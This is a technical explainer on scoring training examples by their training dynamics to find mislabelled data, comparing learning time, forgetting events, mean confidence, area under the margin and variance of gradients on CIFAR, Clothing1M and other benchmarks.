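| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 90 | 461 GB | 0.9 GB |

Most of the scores below need only the two numbers. For a small dataset, the full logits are also worth keeping, because they show which class the network preferred to the given label, and that class is often the correct one. Saving the margin directly is safer than calculating it later from the probability, because the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 once it gets close enough.

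Running totals take even less space. The sum of the probabilities, the sum of their squares and a count of correct predictions are enough to compute several scores. However, these totals can't be used later to recompute a score for a shorter part of the run, which matters because some scores change a great deal with the epoch at which recording stops.

### When to record it, and on which version of the image

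A network computes its outputs for every batch before updating its weights, so saving them requires no extra computation, as Jia, Li and colleagues point out in *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2023). They fill any gaps by interpolating between epochs. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues also recorded each example only when it appeared in a batch, because checking the whole dataset after every update would be far too slow. They therefore missed cases where the network forgot an example and relearned it before its next appearance.

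Recording during the epoch measures different examples on different versions of the network. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, the network has had 390 more updates when it reaches the last batch than when it reached the first. This matters most in the first few epochs, when the network changes fastest. Over a long run, shuffling averages out the difference.

The alternative is to pause after each epoch and run all the training examples through the network without updating it. Swayamdipta and colleagues used the probabilities from these passes. This method evaluates every example with the same weights, but each extra pass takes about a third as long as an epoch of training.

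A separate pass can also use the same unaltered picture every time. Image networks usually train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies, a practice called data augmentation, and a crop can remove the cat's head. Outputs saved during training therefore depend on how the picture happened to be cropped as well as how difficult it is.

Random crops do not seem to ruin the scores. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, removed the examples their score flagged and trained again. The test error fell from 43% to 12% with augmentation and from 51% to 20% without it. However, augmentation also improves the final network, so these figures don't show whether recording with or without it gave the better ranking.

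The length of the run limits how finely a score can rank examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a large language model for five or six epochs, so a learning time measured in epochs could take at most six values. They suggest recording every few updates instead, ignoring the first few until training settles.

### How many runs

To measure how noisy single runs are, Kwok and colleagues trained the same 20-layer network 40 times on CIFAR-10. They averaged each score over five runs and over another five, then compared the two rankings. Depending on the score, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3% to 10%). When they divided the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the images moved from one half to the other between the two sets of runs.

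Most scores also varied more from run to run for harder examples. This makes wrong labels harder to find, since mislabelled examples are mostly among the harder ones. Averaging over more runs helps, but the random error of the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

Toneva and colleagues' figures look more reassuring. Their counts of forgetting events had a correlation of 0.89 between two runs, and 0.98 between the totals from two sets of five runs. The two results are compatible because a correlation over the whole dataset stays high as long as the easiest images have scores far from those of the hardest, even if thousands of images with similar scores change rank.

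Computing several scores from one run does not replace a second run. The scores shared a common difficulty factor that accounted for about 85% of their variation. When Kwok and colleagues used this factor as a score, its ranking of examples changed between sets of runs about as much as the ordinary scores' rankings did. Some closely related scores also agreed more when computed from one run than when averaged over many, which suggests that they reflect the same chance effects of that run.

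Using a smaller network can make repeated runs practical. Toneva and colleagues found that training a simple network with two convolutional layers identified many of the same never-forgotten images as training an 18-layer one. But some images are harder for one architecture than for another, so scores from different kinds of network should be checked for agreement before they are averaged.

### Four invented histories

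To compare the formulas on the same data, suppose a network is learning to tell cats from dogs, and four of its training images are labelled "cat". The table shows the probability the network assigns to "cat" for each image after each of six epochs.

| Image labelled "cat" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cat | .70 | .90 | .95 | .98 | .99 | .99 |
| Hard cat | .40 | .60 | .45 | .65 | .80 | .90 |
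| Ordinary dog | .20 | .10 | .10 | .20 | .40 | .70 |
| Cat-like dog | .60 | .80 | .85 | .90 | .95 | .97 |

The two dogs are mislabelled examples. With two classes, the network predicts "cat" whenever the probability is above 0.5.

### Learning time

Let cₑ be 1 if the network predicts the given label at epoch e, and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest learning time is the first correct epoch:

T = min{e : cₑ = 1}.

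This is 1 for the easy cat, 2 for the hard cat, 6 for the ordinary dog and 1 for the cat-like dog.

A single lucky prediction can set this score. The network gets the hard cat right at epoch 2 and wrong again at epoch 3, but the cat's learning time stays at 2. With two classes, a network that is still guessing at epoch 1 would predict the given label for about half of the mislabelled examples, and those would get a learning time of 1.

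Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, reduce the effect of luck by requiring k correct epochs in a row:

Tₖ = min{e : cₑ = cₑ₋₁ = … = cₑ₋ₖ₊₁ = 1}.

The score is the *last* epoch of the first such streak, so it is always at least k. With k = 1, the score is again the first correct epoch. With k = 2, the easy cat and the cat-like dog both get 2 and the hard cat gets 5. The ordinary dog has no score yet, because the network has predicted "cat" for it only once. If each guess were independent and had a 50% chance of being right, the first two guesses would both be right a quarter of the time, and the first three an eighth.

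Raising k can make the score less useful, because examples without a long enough streak all tie for last place. In a short run there may be many of these, including hard examples that the network learned near the end. A stricter rule uses the epoch after which the network never gets the example wrong again, which is 4 for the hard cat. A single late mistake can change this score by many epochs. Kwok and colleagues found that, unlike most scores, it varied a good deal between runs even for easy examples.

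Learning time depends only on which class has the largest logit, so a probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. Nothing after the first streak affects it. This makes the measure coarse, but it also means that longer training cannot change a learning time an example already has.

Yuan and colleagues tested the k-epoch rule on 45,000 CIFAR images, about 40% of them mislabelled. The table gives the share of mislabelled images among those that met the rule last.

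| Dataset and noise | Last 5,000 | Last 10,000 | Last 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 99.9% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 99.3% | 88.9% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 98.9% | 97.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 91.8% | 86.3% | 78.2% |

About 18,000 images had wrong labels, so a perfect ranking could have filled the last 15,000 places with them. The rule came close under symmetric noise, but more than a fifth of the last 15,000 images had correct labels under instance-dependent noise. The very end of the ranking is reliable in all four cases, but someone who searches further from the end for more errors will find an increasing number of hard examples.

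### Forgetting events

A forgetting event is a change from a correct to an incorrect prediction. The number of them is

F = Σ cₑ(1 − cₑ₊₁),

where the sum runs from the first epoch to the last but one. Each term is 1 if the network is right at epoch e and wrong at the next, and 0 otherwise.

The hard cat has one forgetting event, between epochs 2 and 3, and the other three images have none. By this score the hard cat looks the most suspicious of the four, although its label is correct. The ordinary dog's label is wrong, but the network learned it only at the last epoch and had no time to forget it.

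The result also depends on when training stops. Toneva and colleagues rank examples that the network never learns as if it had forgotten them infinitely often, so if training had stopped after epoch 5, the ordinary dog would have been the most suspicious image. After one more epoch, it ties for the least suspicious. Forgetting counts therefore need long runs. In their 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, the ranking was reasonably close to the final one after 25 epochs and changed little after 75.

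How often networks forget also depends on the dataset. Across five runs on CIFAR-10, networks learned 15,628 images (31.3%) and never forgot them in any run. For handwritten digits the share was 91.7%, and it fell to 75.3% when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way. For CIFAR-100 the share was 7.6%. A count of five forgetting events may therefore be ordinary in one dataset and unusually high in another.

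To check that forgetting wasn't random noise, Toneva and colleagues made a copy of the network and updated it with shuffled versions of the same gradients. Averaged over five runs, the copy forgot each example at most twice, and most examples less than once. The more often the real network forgot an image, the wider the margin by which it tended to misclassify that image when it forgot it (a rank correlation of −0.74). The number of forgetting events had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the epoch when the network first classified the example correctly, so the two scores are related but far from interchangeable.

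The same researchers then randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The images with the most forgetting events were mislabelled, and every mislabelled image had at least one. The network forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels. In this experiment, an image that the network learned and never forgot was almost certain to have a correct label. However, the errors were random, so few of the mislabelled images would have looked like the class they were wrongly given.

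A high count is harder to interpret, because either a wrong label or a nearly unreadable image can produce one. When Toneva and colleagues added heavy pixel noise to 20% of the images and left the labels unchanged, the counts for those images had a distribution much like that of mislabelled images.

On CIFAR-100, the 36 most forgotten images all appear in the training set more than once, with different labels. One photograph is labelled both "girl" and "baby", and another both "mouse" and "shrew". The network cannot fit both labels, so each update towards one partly undoes the other. Finding such duplicates helps clean a dataset, but both labels may be correct, as with "girl" and "baby".

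### Mean confidence and variability

The first two scores use only right and wrong predictions. Mean confidence uses the probability pₑ of the given label:

μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ,

and variability is its standard deviation over the epochs:

σ = √[(1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²].

For the easy cat, the probabilities add up to 5.51, so the mean confidence is 0.92. Its variability is 0.10. The hard cat has a mean confidence of 0.63 and a variability of 0.18. The same two values are 0.28 and 0.21 for the ordinary dog, and 0.85 and 0.12 for the cat-like dog.

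*Dataset Cartography* gets its name from a map with variability on the horizontal axis and mean confidence on the vertical one. Because σ² can be at most μ(1 − μ), the examples lie under a curve that bulges to the right, and only those with middling confidence can have high variability. Swayamdipta and colleagues divide the map into three regions:

- **Easy-to-learn** examples have high confidence and low variability. They make up most of the four text datasets in the study.
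- **Ambiguous** examples have high variability, because the network's probability for the given label changes a lot during training.
- **Hard-to-learn** examples have low confidence and low variability. The network rarely predicts their given labels, and many of those labels are wrong.

The last name can mislead because this region contains both mislabelled examples and hard but correctly labelled ones. The borders between regions depend on how many examples are selected. The researchers ranked the examples by each measure and selected, for instance, the top third, mainly to train new models on those subsets.

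An example can also move across the map during training. After four epochs, the ordinary dog has a mean confidence of 0.15 and a variability of 0.05, which puts it in the hard-to-learn corner. Two epochs later, its variability is 0.21, the highest of the four images, because the network has started to memorise its label. The hard cat's variability rises from 0.10 to 0.18 over the same two epochs. The dog therefore has lower variability than the hard cat at epoch 4 but higher variability at epoch 6, while its mean confidence is lower at both epochs.

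To test whether low confidence indicates a wrong label, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the training labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank and two possible words to fill it. After they retrained the model, the flipped examples had lower mean confidence than before, and some had higher variability. A simple classifier that used only mean confidence then separated flipped from unflipped examples without error.

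The test was easy in two ways. The researchers flipped the labels of only easy-to-learn examples, to avoid picking any that were already wrong, so each new error was in a sentence the model had learned easily with its correct label. They also tested the classifier on equal numbers of flipped and unflipped examples. In a real dataset with 1% errors, if a classifier caught every error but also flagged 2% of the correct labels, about two thirds of the examples it flagged would be correctly labelled.

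Their check on real errors is more informative. The classifier flagged about 15,000 of the roughly 550,000 sentence pairs in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. For WinoGrande the figures were 67% and 13%, but the paper reports sampling 50 flagged sentences when the classifier had flagged only 31, so the SNLI result is more reliable. The percentages for both datasets count wrong labels and ambiguous sentences together, so they don't show how many of the flagged labels were wrong.

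### Area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues average the margin instead of the probability. If zₑ,ⱼ is the logit for class j at epoch e and y is the given label, the margin and its average are

Mₑ = zₑ,ᵧ − max zₑ,ⱼ over all j ≠ y

AUM = (1/E) Σ Mₑ.

Area under the margin (AUM) is named after a plot of the margin against the epochs. An example has a high AUM if its given label leads by a wide margin for most of training, and a negative AUM if another class usually leads.

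With two classes, the margin equals ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the assigned label. For the ordinary dog, the six margins are −1.39, −2.20, −2.20, −1.39, −0.41 and 0.85, so the AUM, which is their average, is −1.12. The AUM is 3.18 for the easy cat, 0.67 for the hard cat and 2.02 for the cat-like dog.

The margin is meant to separate hard from mislabelled examples better than the loss does, because it also depends on the strongest competing class. Suppose there are ten classes, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.10 for each of two pictures labelled "dog". The first shows a rare breed, and the network gives every class 0.10. The second is a mislabelled picture of a bird, and the network gives "bird" 0.82 and each of the other eight classes 0.01.

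| Picture labelled "dog" | Probability of "dog" | Strongest other class | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare breed of dog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Bird | 0.10 | 0.82 | 2.30 | −2.10 |

The loss depends only on the probability of the given label, so it is the same for both pictures. The margin is much lower for the bird, because training on other birds raises its "bird" logit. For a rare dog, training usually doesn't raise any other class's logit as much. Pleiss and colleagues plotted average logits for groups of 50 CIFAR-10 images. For both easy and hard dogs, the "dog" logit grew larger than all the others, while for birds labelled "dog", the "bird" logit was well above the others for most of training.

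This argument requires at least three classes. With two, the probability of the given label determines the margin, so at any single epoch the margin and the loss rank the examples identically. The argument also does not apply to a hard example that strongly resembles one other class, such as a wolf-like dog in a dataset that includes wolves, because its margin can be as negative as a mislabelled example's. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. Because zero is a poor cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues set theirs using deliberately mislabelled examples.

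Averaging over epochs matters at least as much as using the margin. In a plot of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled image, the margins crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. AUM rankings from networks of different depths and designs had correlations above 0.98, compared with about 0.75 for rankings by training loss or by the margin without averaging. The better agreement seems to come from the averaging, so it is not evidence that margins are better than losses.

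The average has to cover only the epochs before the network memorises the wrong labels. Suppose training on the four images continued for another 14 epochs, with the network giving each image's assigned label a probability of 0.99. The difference in AUM between the hard cat and the ordinary dog would shrink from 1.79 to 0.54, and the difference in mean confidence from 0.35 to 0.11.

Pleiss and colleagues therefore record only up to the first planned drop in the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates. After such a drop, networks usually converge and fit the remaining examples. In the CIFAR experiments, the first drop came at epoch 150 of 300. The researchers also reduced the batch size from 256 to 64 for the recording run, because the noisier updates slowed memorisation.

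Some papers use the same name for a slightly different score. Kwok and colleagues calculate the margin as the probability of the given label minus the largest other probability. With two classes, this is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the given label, so its average ranks examples in the same order as mean confidence. The logit version can give a different order because it keeps rising after the probability is close to 1.

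### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, measure something that the table of logits does not contain. At several points in training, they calculate how strongly each pixel affects the logit for the image's class. If Sₜ,ᵢ is this gradient for pixel i at saved state t of the network, and S̄ᵢ is its average over T states, the score for the pixel is

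vᵢ = (1/√T) Σ (Sₜ,ᵢ − S̄ᵢ)².

This is the ordinary variance multiplied by √T, which does not affect the ranking as long as T is the same for every image. The image's score is the average of vᵢ over all its pixels. The last step is to subtract the average score of the image's class and divide by the standard deviation within that class, so that each image is compared only with others that have the same label.

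The score is high if the network keeps changing which parts of the picture it relies on. Agarwal and colleagues found that, late in training, scores were low for objects in the middle of a plain background and high for cluttered scenes, extreme close-ups and unusual angles. Three saved states were enough for a stable ranking, but each one requires an extra backward pass for every image. Each state also produces 1,024 gradients for a 32 by 32 image, compared with ten logits on CIFAR-10.

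The meaning of the score reverses during training. Agarwal and colleagues found that test images with high scores had the lowest error rates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when they computed the score from states in the first three epochs. When they used the last three epochs, the images with high scores had the highest error rates. They attribute this to easy examples driving most of the changes at first and difficult ones doing so later. A variance-of-gradients score can therefore be interpreted only if the reader knows which epochs it comes from, and a score that covers the whole run mixes two opposite signals.

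The evidence that the score finds wrong labels is weak. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, trained until the network fitted all the labels, and compared the average scores of examples with shuffled and untouched labels. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 10,000 shuffled and 40,000 untouched labels, a difference of about 4% of a standard deviation would be enough to reach that level, and the two groups' scores would then overlap almost completely. The test shows that wrong labels affect the score on average, but not that the score can identify individual wrong labels.

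The score can also use the gradient for the class the network *predicts*, so it works on unlabelled images. Like entropy, this version does not use the given label.

### The four histories side by side

Pickler and colleagues describe scores of this kind by three choices: whether the network has trained on the example, how to measure its disagreement with the label at a single epoch, and how to combine the measurements across epochs. This scheme helps compare the scores' accuracy and shows how similar the logit-based scores are. All the scores above come from networks that have trained on the example. The table gives these scores and the average loss for the four images.

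| Score | Easy cat | Hard cat | Ordinary dog | Cat-like dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct epoch | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Two correct epochs in a row | 2 | 5 | not yet | 2 |
| Correct for good from epoch | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean confidence | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Variability | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average loss | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
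| Area under the margin | 3.18 | 0.67 | −1.12 | 2.02 |

Every score except the number of forgetting events ranks the ordinary dog as the most suspicious image, though variability does so only narrowly. Mean confidence, average loss and the area under the margin rank the images in the same order, which is common with only two classes.

None of the scores singles out the cat-like dog. Every score rates it as no more than slightly more suspicious than the easy cat, and much less suspicious than the hard cat, whose label is correct. Someone who rechecked the two most suspicious images would correct one wrong label, confirm one right label and leave the cat-like dog labelled as a cat.

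Yuan and colleagues found real images like this among those their method wrongly kept on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. The images looked like typical members of the wrong classes they were labelled as, such as "deer", "truck" or "frog". In the ranking by learning time, their average position was about 22,300 out of 45,000. After the researchers corrected the labels, their average position rose to about 28,500, so the network took longer to learn the right labels than the wrong ones. Ranking by loss gave a similar result.

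A more elaborate summary of the curve can help with less extreme cases. Jia and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some examples in a dataset, then trained a small recurrent network, which processes sequences, to recognise them from the probability assigned to the given label at each epoch. This network can use details that an average discards, such as when the probability rises and how much it fluctuates afterwards. After training on CIFAR-100 with artificial errors, it also worked on other image datasets. For three mislabelled images that the researchers examined more closely, the first half of the training history mattered most to its decision.

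No such detector can reliably identify the cat-like dog from its history alone. A correctly labelled cat could have the same six probabilities, and a detector that uses only those numbers would give both images the same score.

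## Choosing a score and a cut-off, and measuring how many wrong labels are found

Some wrong labels can't be detected from the training history, so anyone using a score needs to know how many errors it is likely to miss. That depends partly on how many examples a person rechecks, since a long enough list of flagged examples would include every error. To compare scores fairly, Pickler and colleagues used each one to flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, then counted the errors it missed. The share of mislabelled examples missed is called the false negative rate.

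### What the false negative rate means for 50,000 images

In a set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% symmetric noise, 10,000 labels are wrong, so the list contains the 10,000 most suspicious images. The area under the margin (AUM), which averages the margin over epochs, has a false negative rate of 7.1% here. It misses about 706 wrong labels and finds the other 9,294. Correctly labelled images fill the remaining 706 places on the list.

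The two numbers are equal because

errors missed = all errors − errors found

false alarms = images flagged − errors found

and the number of images flagged is the number of errors. So the one figure gives both the share of errors that the list misses and the share of the list that a reviewer checks for nothing. If the reviewer corrects every error on the list, as Pickler and colleagues assume, 706 of the 50,000 labels are still wrong, or 1.4%.

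| Ranking by | Errors missed | Number missed | Labels still wrong after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 80% | 8,000 | 16.0% |
| First correct epoch | 19.2% | 1,915 | 3.8% |
| Loss at the last epoch | 9.0% | 902 | 1.8% |
| Mean confidence | 7.6% | 763 | 1.5% |
| AUM | 7.1% | 706 | 1.4% |

The order in which a network learns its examples clearly carries information, but the first correct epoch, the most direct measure of learning time, is a poor way to extract it. It misses more than twice as many label errors as the loss of the finished network.

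A shorter list misses more wrong labels. If the list contains a share b of the dataset and the noise rate η is larger than b, even a perfect ranking misses a fraction 1 − b/η of the wrong labels. Someone with time to check only 5,000 of these images would miss at least half of the wrong labels.

### Seventeen settings

Pickler and colleagues ran this test in 17 settings. Six used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with artificial label errors, four used images with label errors from human annotators or web pages, and seven used tables of measurements with 20% symmetric label noise. In each setting, they trained an ordinary network and chose how long to train it by its accuracy on held-out examples with noisy labels, since a real user would have no clean labels.

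Most of the scores came from networks that had trained on the examples they scored. The researchers measured disagreement with the label by the loss, the margin, or whether the prediction differed from the label. They then combined the epochs into one score, using the last epoch, the first epoch with a correct prediction, an average over all epochs, or other methods.

Eight of the combinations they tested were new. The most consistent of these averages the probability of each class over all epochs and only then computes a margin:

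score = ln p̄ᵧ − ln(max p̄ₖ over all k ≠ y),

where p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k and y is the given label. A low score is suspicious. AUM does the two steps in the opposite order, taking the margin at every epoch and averaging the margins. With only two classes the margin of averaged probabilities ranks examples exactly as mean confidence does, because p̄ᵧ determines the other probability.

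The table gives the percentage of errors missed in six of the image settings. "Share of wrong epochs" is the fraction of epochs at which the network's prediction differs from the given label.

| Score | CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-10, pair-flip 20% | CIFAR-100, pair-flip 20% | CIFAR-10N aggregate | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct epoch | 19.2 | 22.0 | 25.8 | 47.1 | 44.9 | 42.8 |
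| Loss at the last epoch | 9.0 | 13.3 | 49.3 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Average loss | 7.5 | 15.6 | 47.1 | 26.3 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| Mean confidence | 7.6 | 8.1 | 41.4 | 25.2 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Share of wrong epochs | 7.6 | 5.6 | 17.7 | 23.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| AUM | 7.1 | 8.3 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Margin of averaged probabilities | 7.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 | 23.4 | 28.4 | 35.1 |

The choice of average makes little difference under symmetric noise, but under pair-flip noise on CIFAR-100, mean confidence misses more than twice as many wrong labels as the margin of averaged probabilities.

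This happens because the network learns how often pair-flip noise swaps one class for another. If a fifth of the wolves in a dataset carry the label "fox", the network learns to give any wolf a probability of about 0.20 for "fox" and 0.80 for "wolf". A hard but correctly labelled fox might get 0.10 for "fox", 0.15 for some other class and very little for each of the rest of the 100 classes. Mean confidence ranks this fox as more suspicious than a wolf labelled "fox", because 0.10 is less than 0.20. The margin compares the label with its strongest competitor. It is ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 for the mislabelled wolf and ln(0.10/0.15) = −0.41 for the fox, so it correctly ranks the wolf as more suspicious. With 100 classes, many hard images get a low probability for their own label, so mean confidence often makes this mistake.

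This also explains why the first correct epoch, the worst score in most columns of the table, beats mean confidence and both versions of the loss on CIFAR-100 with pair-flip noise. A prediction is correct only when the network assigns the given label a higher probability than every other class, so the first correct epoch already takes the strongest competing class into account.

Human errors are harder to find than either kind of artificial error on CIFAR-10. In the aggregate labels of CIFAR-10N, about 4,500 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, and the best score misses about 1,050 of them, or 23%. In the "worst" labels for the same images, 40.2% are wrong, and the best score misses 12.6% of those. Part of the difference arises because the list of suspected labels is longer for the worst labels. Picking the same number of labels at random would miss 60% of the errors there, compared with 91% in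 the aggregate labels. But the aggregate labels are wrong only where most annotators disagreed with the official label, and those images are probably more confusing to a network too.

For Clothing1M, Pickler and colleagues used only the images that have both a web label and a verified one. The 28.4% of wrong labels missed there include some from a class in which most labels are wrong, and most of the scores did no better than chance on that class.

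They recommend the margin of averaged probabilities as the default when nothing is known about the errors. This seems right for images, where it came within two percentage points of the best score in all ten settings. Their broader claim that it stays near the best in all 17 settings is too generous. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, it missed 30.6% of the errors, while CTRL, a method that groups examples by the shape of their loss curves, missed as few as 20.9%. On human activity data from motion sensors, the figures were 8.3% and 3.9%.

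CTRL is a riskier choice, however. One version of it missed 40.9% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, where AUM missed 9.0%, even though the researchers had given CTRL the true noise rate. Averaging the network's weights instead of its outputs over the epochs did well on several of the tabular datasets but badly on images, probably because the average includes weights from the first few epochs, when the network still fits the images poorly.

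### Why an average beats the first correct epoch

The share of wrong epochs and the first correct epoch are both calculated from the same record of whether the network's prediction was correct at each epoch. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, the share of wrong epochs misses 7.6% of the wrong labels, while the first correct epoch misses 19.2%. So most of the wrong labels missed by the first correct epoch are missed because it ignores all later predictions.

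Suppose a network trains for ten epochs. It gets a hard image wrong for the first five epochs and right from epoch 6 onwards. For a mislabelled image, it predicts the given label only once, by luck, at epoch 3. The learning time, which is the first epoch at which the network predicts the given label, is 6 for the hard image and 3 for the mislabelled one, so this score wrongly ranks the hard image as more likely to be mislabelled. The share of epochs at which the network disagrees with the given label ranks the two images correctly, at 0.5 for the hard image and 0.9 for the mislabelled one.

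Such lucky predictions are common in a large dataset. If the network had a 5% chance of predicting the wrong label independently at each epoch, then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the mislabelled images would get a learning time of 5 or less. Real predictions are not independent across epochs, but Pickler and colleagues give the same explanation, that one passing prediction can permanently set the score.

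Ties are a smaller problem. With 63 epochs of training, the first correct epoch can take only 64 values, counting "never", so many images tie and their order is arbitrary. But the share of wrong epochs can also take only 64 values, and that score does well.

The benchmark measured learning time only as the first epoch with a correct prediction, as the method's inventors had recommended. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this measure than against stricter versions that require several correct epochs in a row.

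Averaging the loss over epochs also makes the result less sensitive to the choice of last epoch than using the last epoch alone. On the mushroom dataset, where the network had memorised many of the wrong labels by the end of training, the final loss missed 2.7% of the errors and the average loss missed 0.2%.

### Why cross-validation rarely helped

A network can't memorise the label of an example it has never trained on, so one option is to split the data into, say, five parts and train five networks, each with a different part left out. Each network then scores the part it did not see. Confident learning, an older family of methods, usually uses this procedure. It estimates from a network's probabilities how often examples of each class are given each wrong label.

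Cross-validation usually made detection worse. For AUM, it raised the share of errors missed from 7.1% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, from 8.3% to 18.7% with pair-flip noise, and from 22.2% to 35.5% on CIFAR-100 with pair-flip noise. With human errors the increase was slight, from 23.9% to 25.7% on the aggregate labels and from 29.1% to 29.4% on Clothing1M.

Pickler and colleagues suggest two reasons, though they tested neither. The first is that each network trains on less data and so learns the shared patterns less well. The second is that the scores come from different networks, and if one is consistently more confident than the others, its scores may dominate the overall ranking. Ranking the examples separately within each part would avoid the second problem, but the parts do not contain the same share of errors.

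Cross-validation helped some scores that use only one epoch. On the mushroom data, it reduced the share of wrong labels that the final margin missed from 2.7% to 0.9%. AUM without cross-validation missed only 0.2%, in a fraction of the computing time. Averaging over epochs already protects against moderate memorisation, so cross-validation adds little.

Confident learning did no better. On the aggregate labels of CIFAR-10N, its best variant did use cross-validation and missed 29.5% of the errors. Several of its variants determine how many examples to flag, so requiring a fixed number might have made the comparison unfair. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated it for three of these variants and CTRL, this time using the margin of averaged probabilities to flag as many examples as each method had flagged. The margin missed fewer errors in 39 of the 40 comparisons.

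### Text, transformers and other gaps

The benchmark includes no text, audio or time series, and it doesn't test transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It also has no artificial instance-dependent noise, although it does include some real noise of this kind, because the errors in CIFAR-10N's human labels depend on the image.

Two papers from a group in Toronto give some evidence on transformers for images. In both, the group started with a network already trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only its last layers. They report AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so their figures can't be compared directly with the benchmark's.

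On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, *LiLAW* reports an AUC of 0.97 for AUM after three epochs and 0.96 after ten. The number of forgetting events, which needs a much longer run to be useful, had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.58.

The ranking of the scores changed on medical images. In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) added 20% symmetric label noise to a collection of organ scans. The variance of gradients reached an AUC of 0.91, ahead of AUM at 0.87, while forgetting events again did poorly at 0.60. This is better evidence for the variance of gradients than its inventors gave, but it comes from one dataset with artificial errors. Margins still look like a sensible default for transformers, though it is less certain that they are the best one.

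### A review budget or a checked sample

The benchmark's list is as long as the number of errors, which nobody knows in a real dataset. Often that number isn't needed, because if a person will check every flagged example, the cut-off can be the number of examples there is time to check. The reviewer starts with the most suspicious examples and counts the wrong labels. If 400 of the first 500 labels are wrong, each correction takes an average of 1.25 checks. If a later batch of 500 contains 25 errors, each correction takes 20 checks, and it may be time to stop.

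A program that removes or changes labels without review needs a cut-off in advance. One way to get it is to estimate the noise rate from a random sample. If someone checks 400 random labels and finds 80 wrong, the estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/400) ≈ 0.04,

or four percentage points. In a dataset of 50,000, this means between about 8,000 and 12,000 errors. The sample has to be random, because labels from the suspicious end of the ranking would make the noise rate look far too high.

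Researchers can also use the checked labels to try to improve the score. Pickler and colleagues trained networks for twice the usual time and used labels known to be right or wrong to choose which window of epochs to average, out of up to 1,250. They then measured the results on other examples.

| Setting | No checked labels | 1% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 7.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
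| CIFAR-100, pair-flip 20% | 17.6% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 23.3% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| Clothing1M | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.4% |
| Mushrooms, symmetric 20% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 0.9% |

These are the shares of errors that the margin of averaged probabilities misses. The gains are mostly small, and the mushroom result shows the risk of choosing a window from too few errors. One per cent of that dataset is about 59 examples, of which perhaps 12 are mislabelled, so a bad window can look as good as the best one by chance. Checking 10% of CIFAR-10 means checking 5,000 labels, half as many as are on the list of suspects. Most people would correct more errors by spending that time checking the suspects instead.

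### Planted errors in an extra class

Pleiss and colleagues set the cut-off without any checked labels, by adding errors of their own and seeing what scores they get. For a dataset with N examples and c classes, the procedure is:

1. Pick N/(c + 1) examples at random and give them all a new label, class c + 1, which stands for nothing. For 45,000 images in ten classes, that is about 4,091 images.
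2. Add one more output to the network, and train it until the first planned drop in the learning rate.
3. Compute the AUM of every example, and find the value that 99% of the planted examples fall below.
4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different planted set, so that the examples planted the first time also get a verdict.

The planted images have nothing in common except their label, so the network can fit that label only by memorising them one at a time, as with real errors. Giving them random labels from the existing classes would work less well, because some of those labels would accidentally correct an error and the rest would teach the network to confuse real classes. The extra class contains about as many images as an average real class.

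The two training runs each stop about halfway, so together they take roughly as long as one ordinary run. The exact percentile matters little. With 40% of the labels wrong on CIFAR-100, a network trained on the remaining data had a test error of 39% with the 99th percentile and 41% with the 90th. In tests with symmetric noise, the method usually found a larger share of the errors than competing methods, with fewer false alarms. It did best at high noise rates, where it found at least 90% of the errors, and at least 90% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

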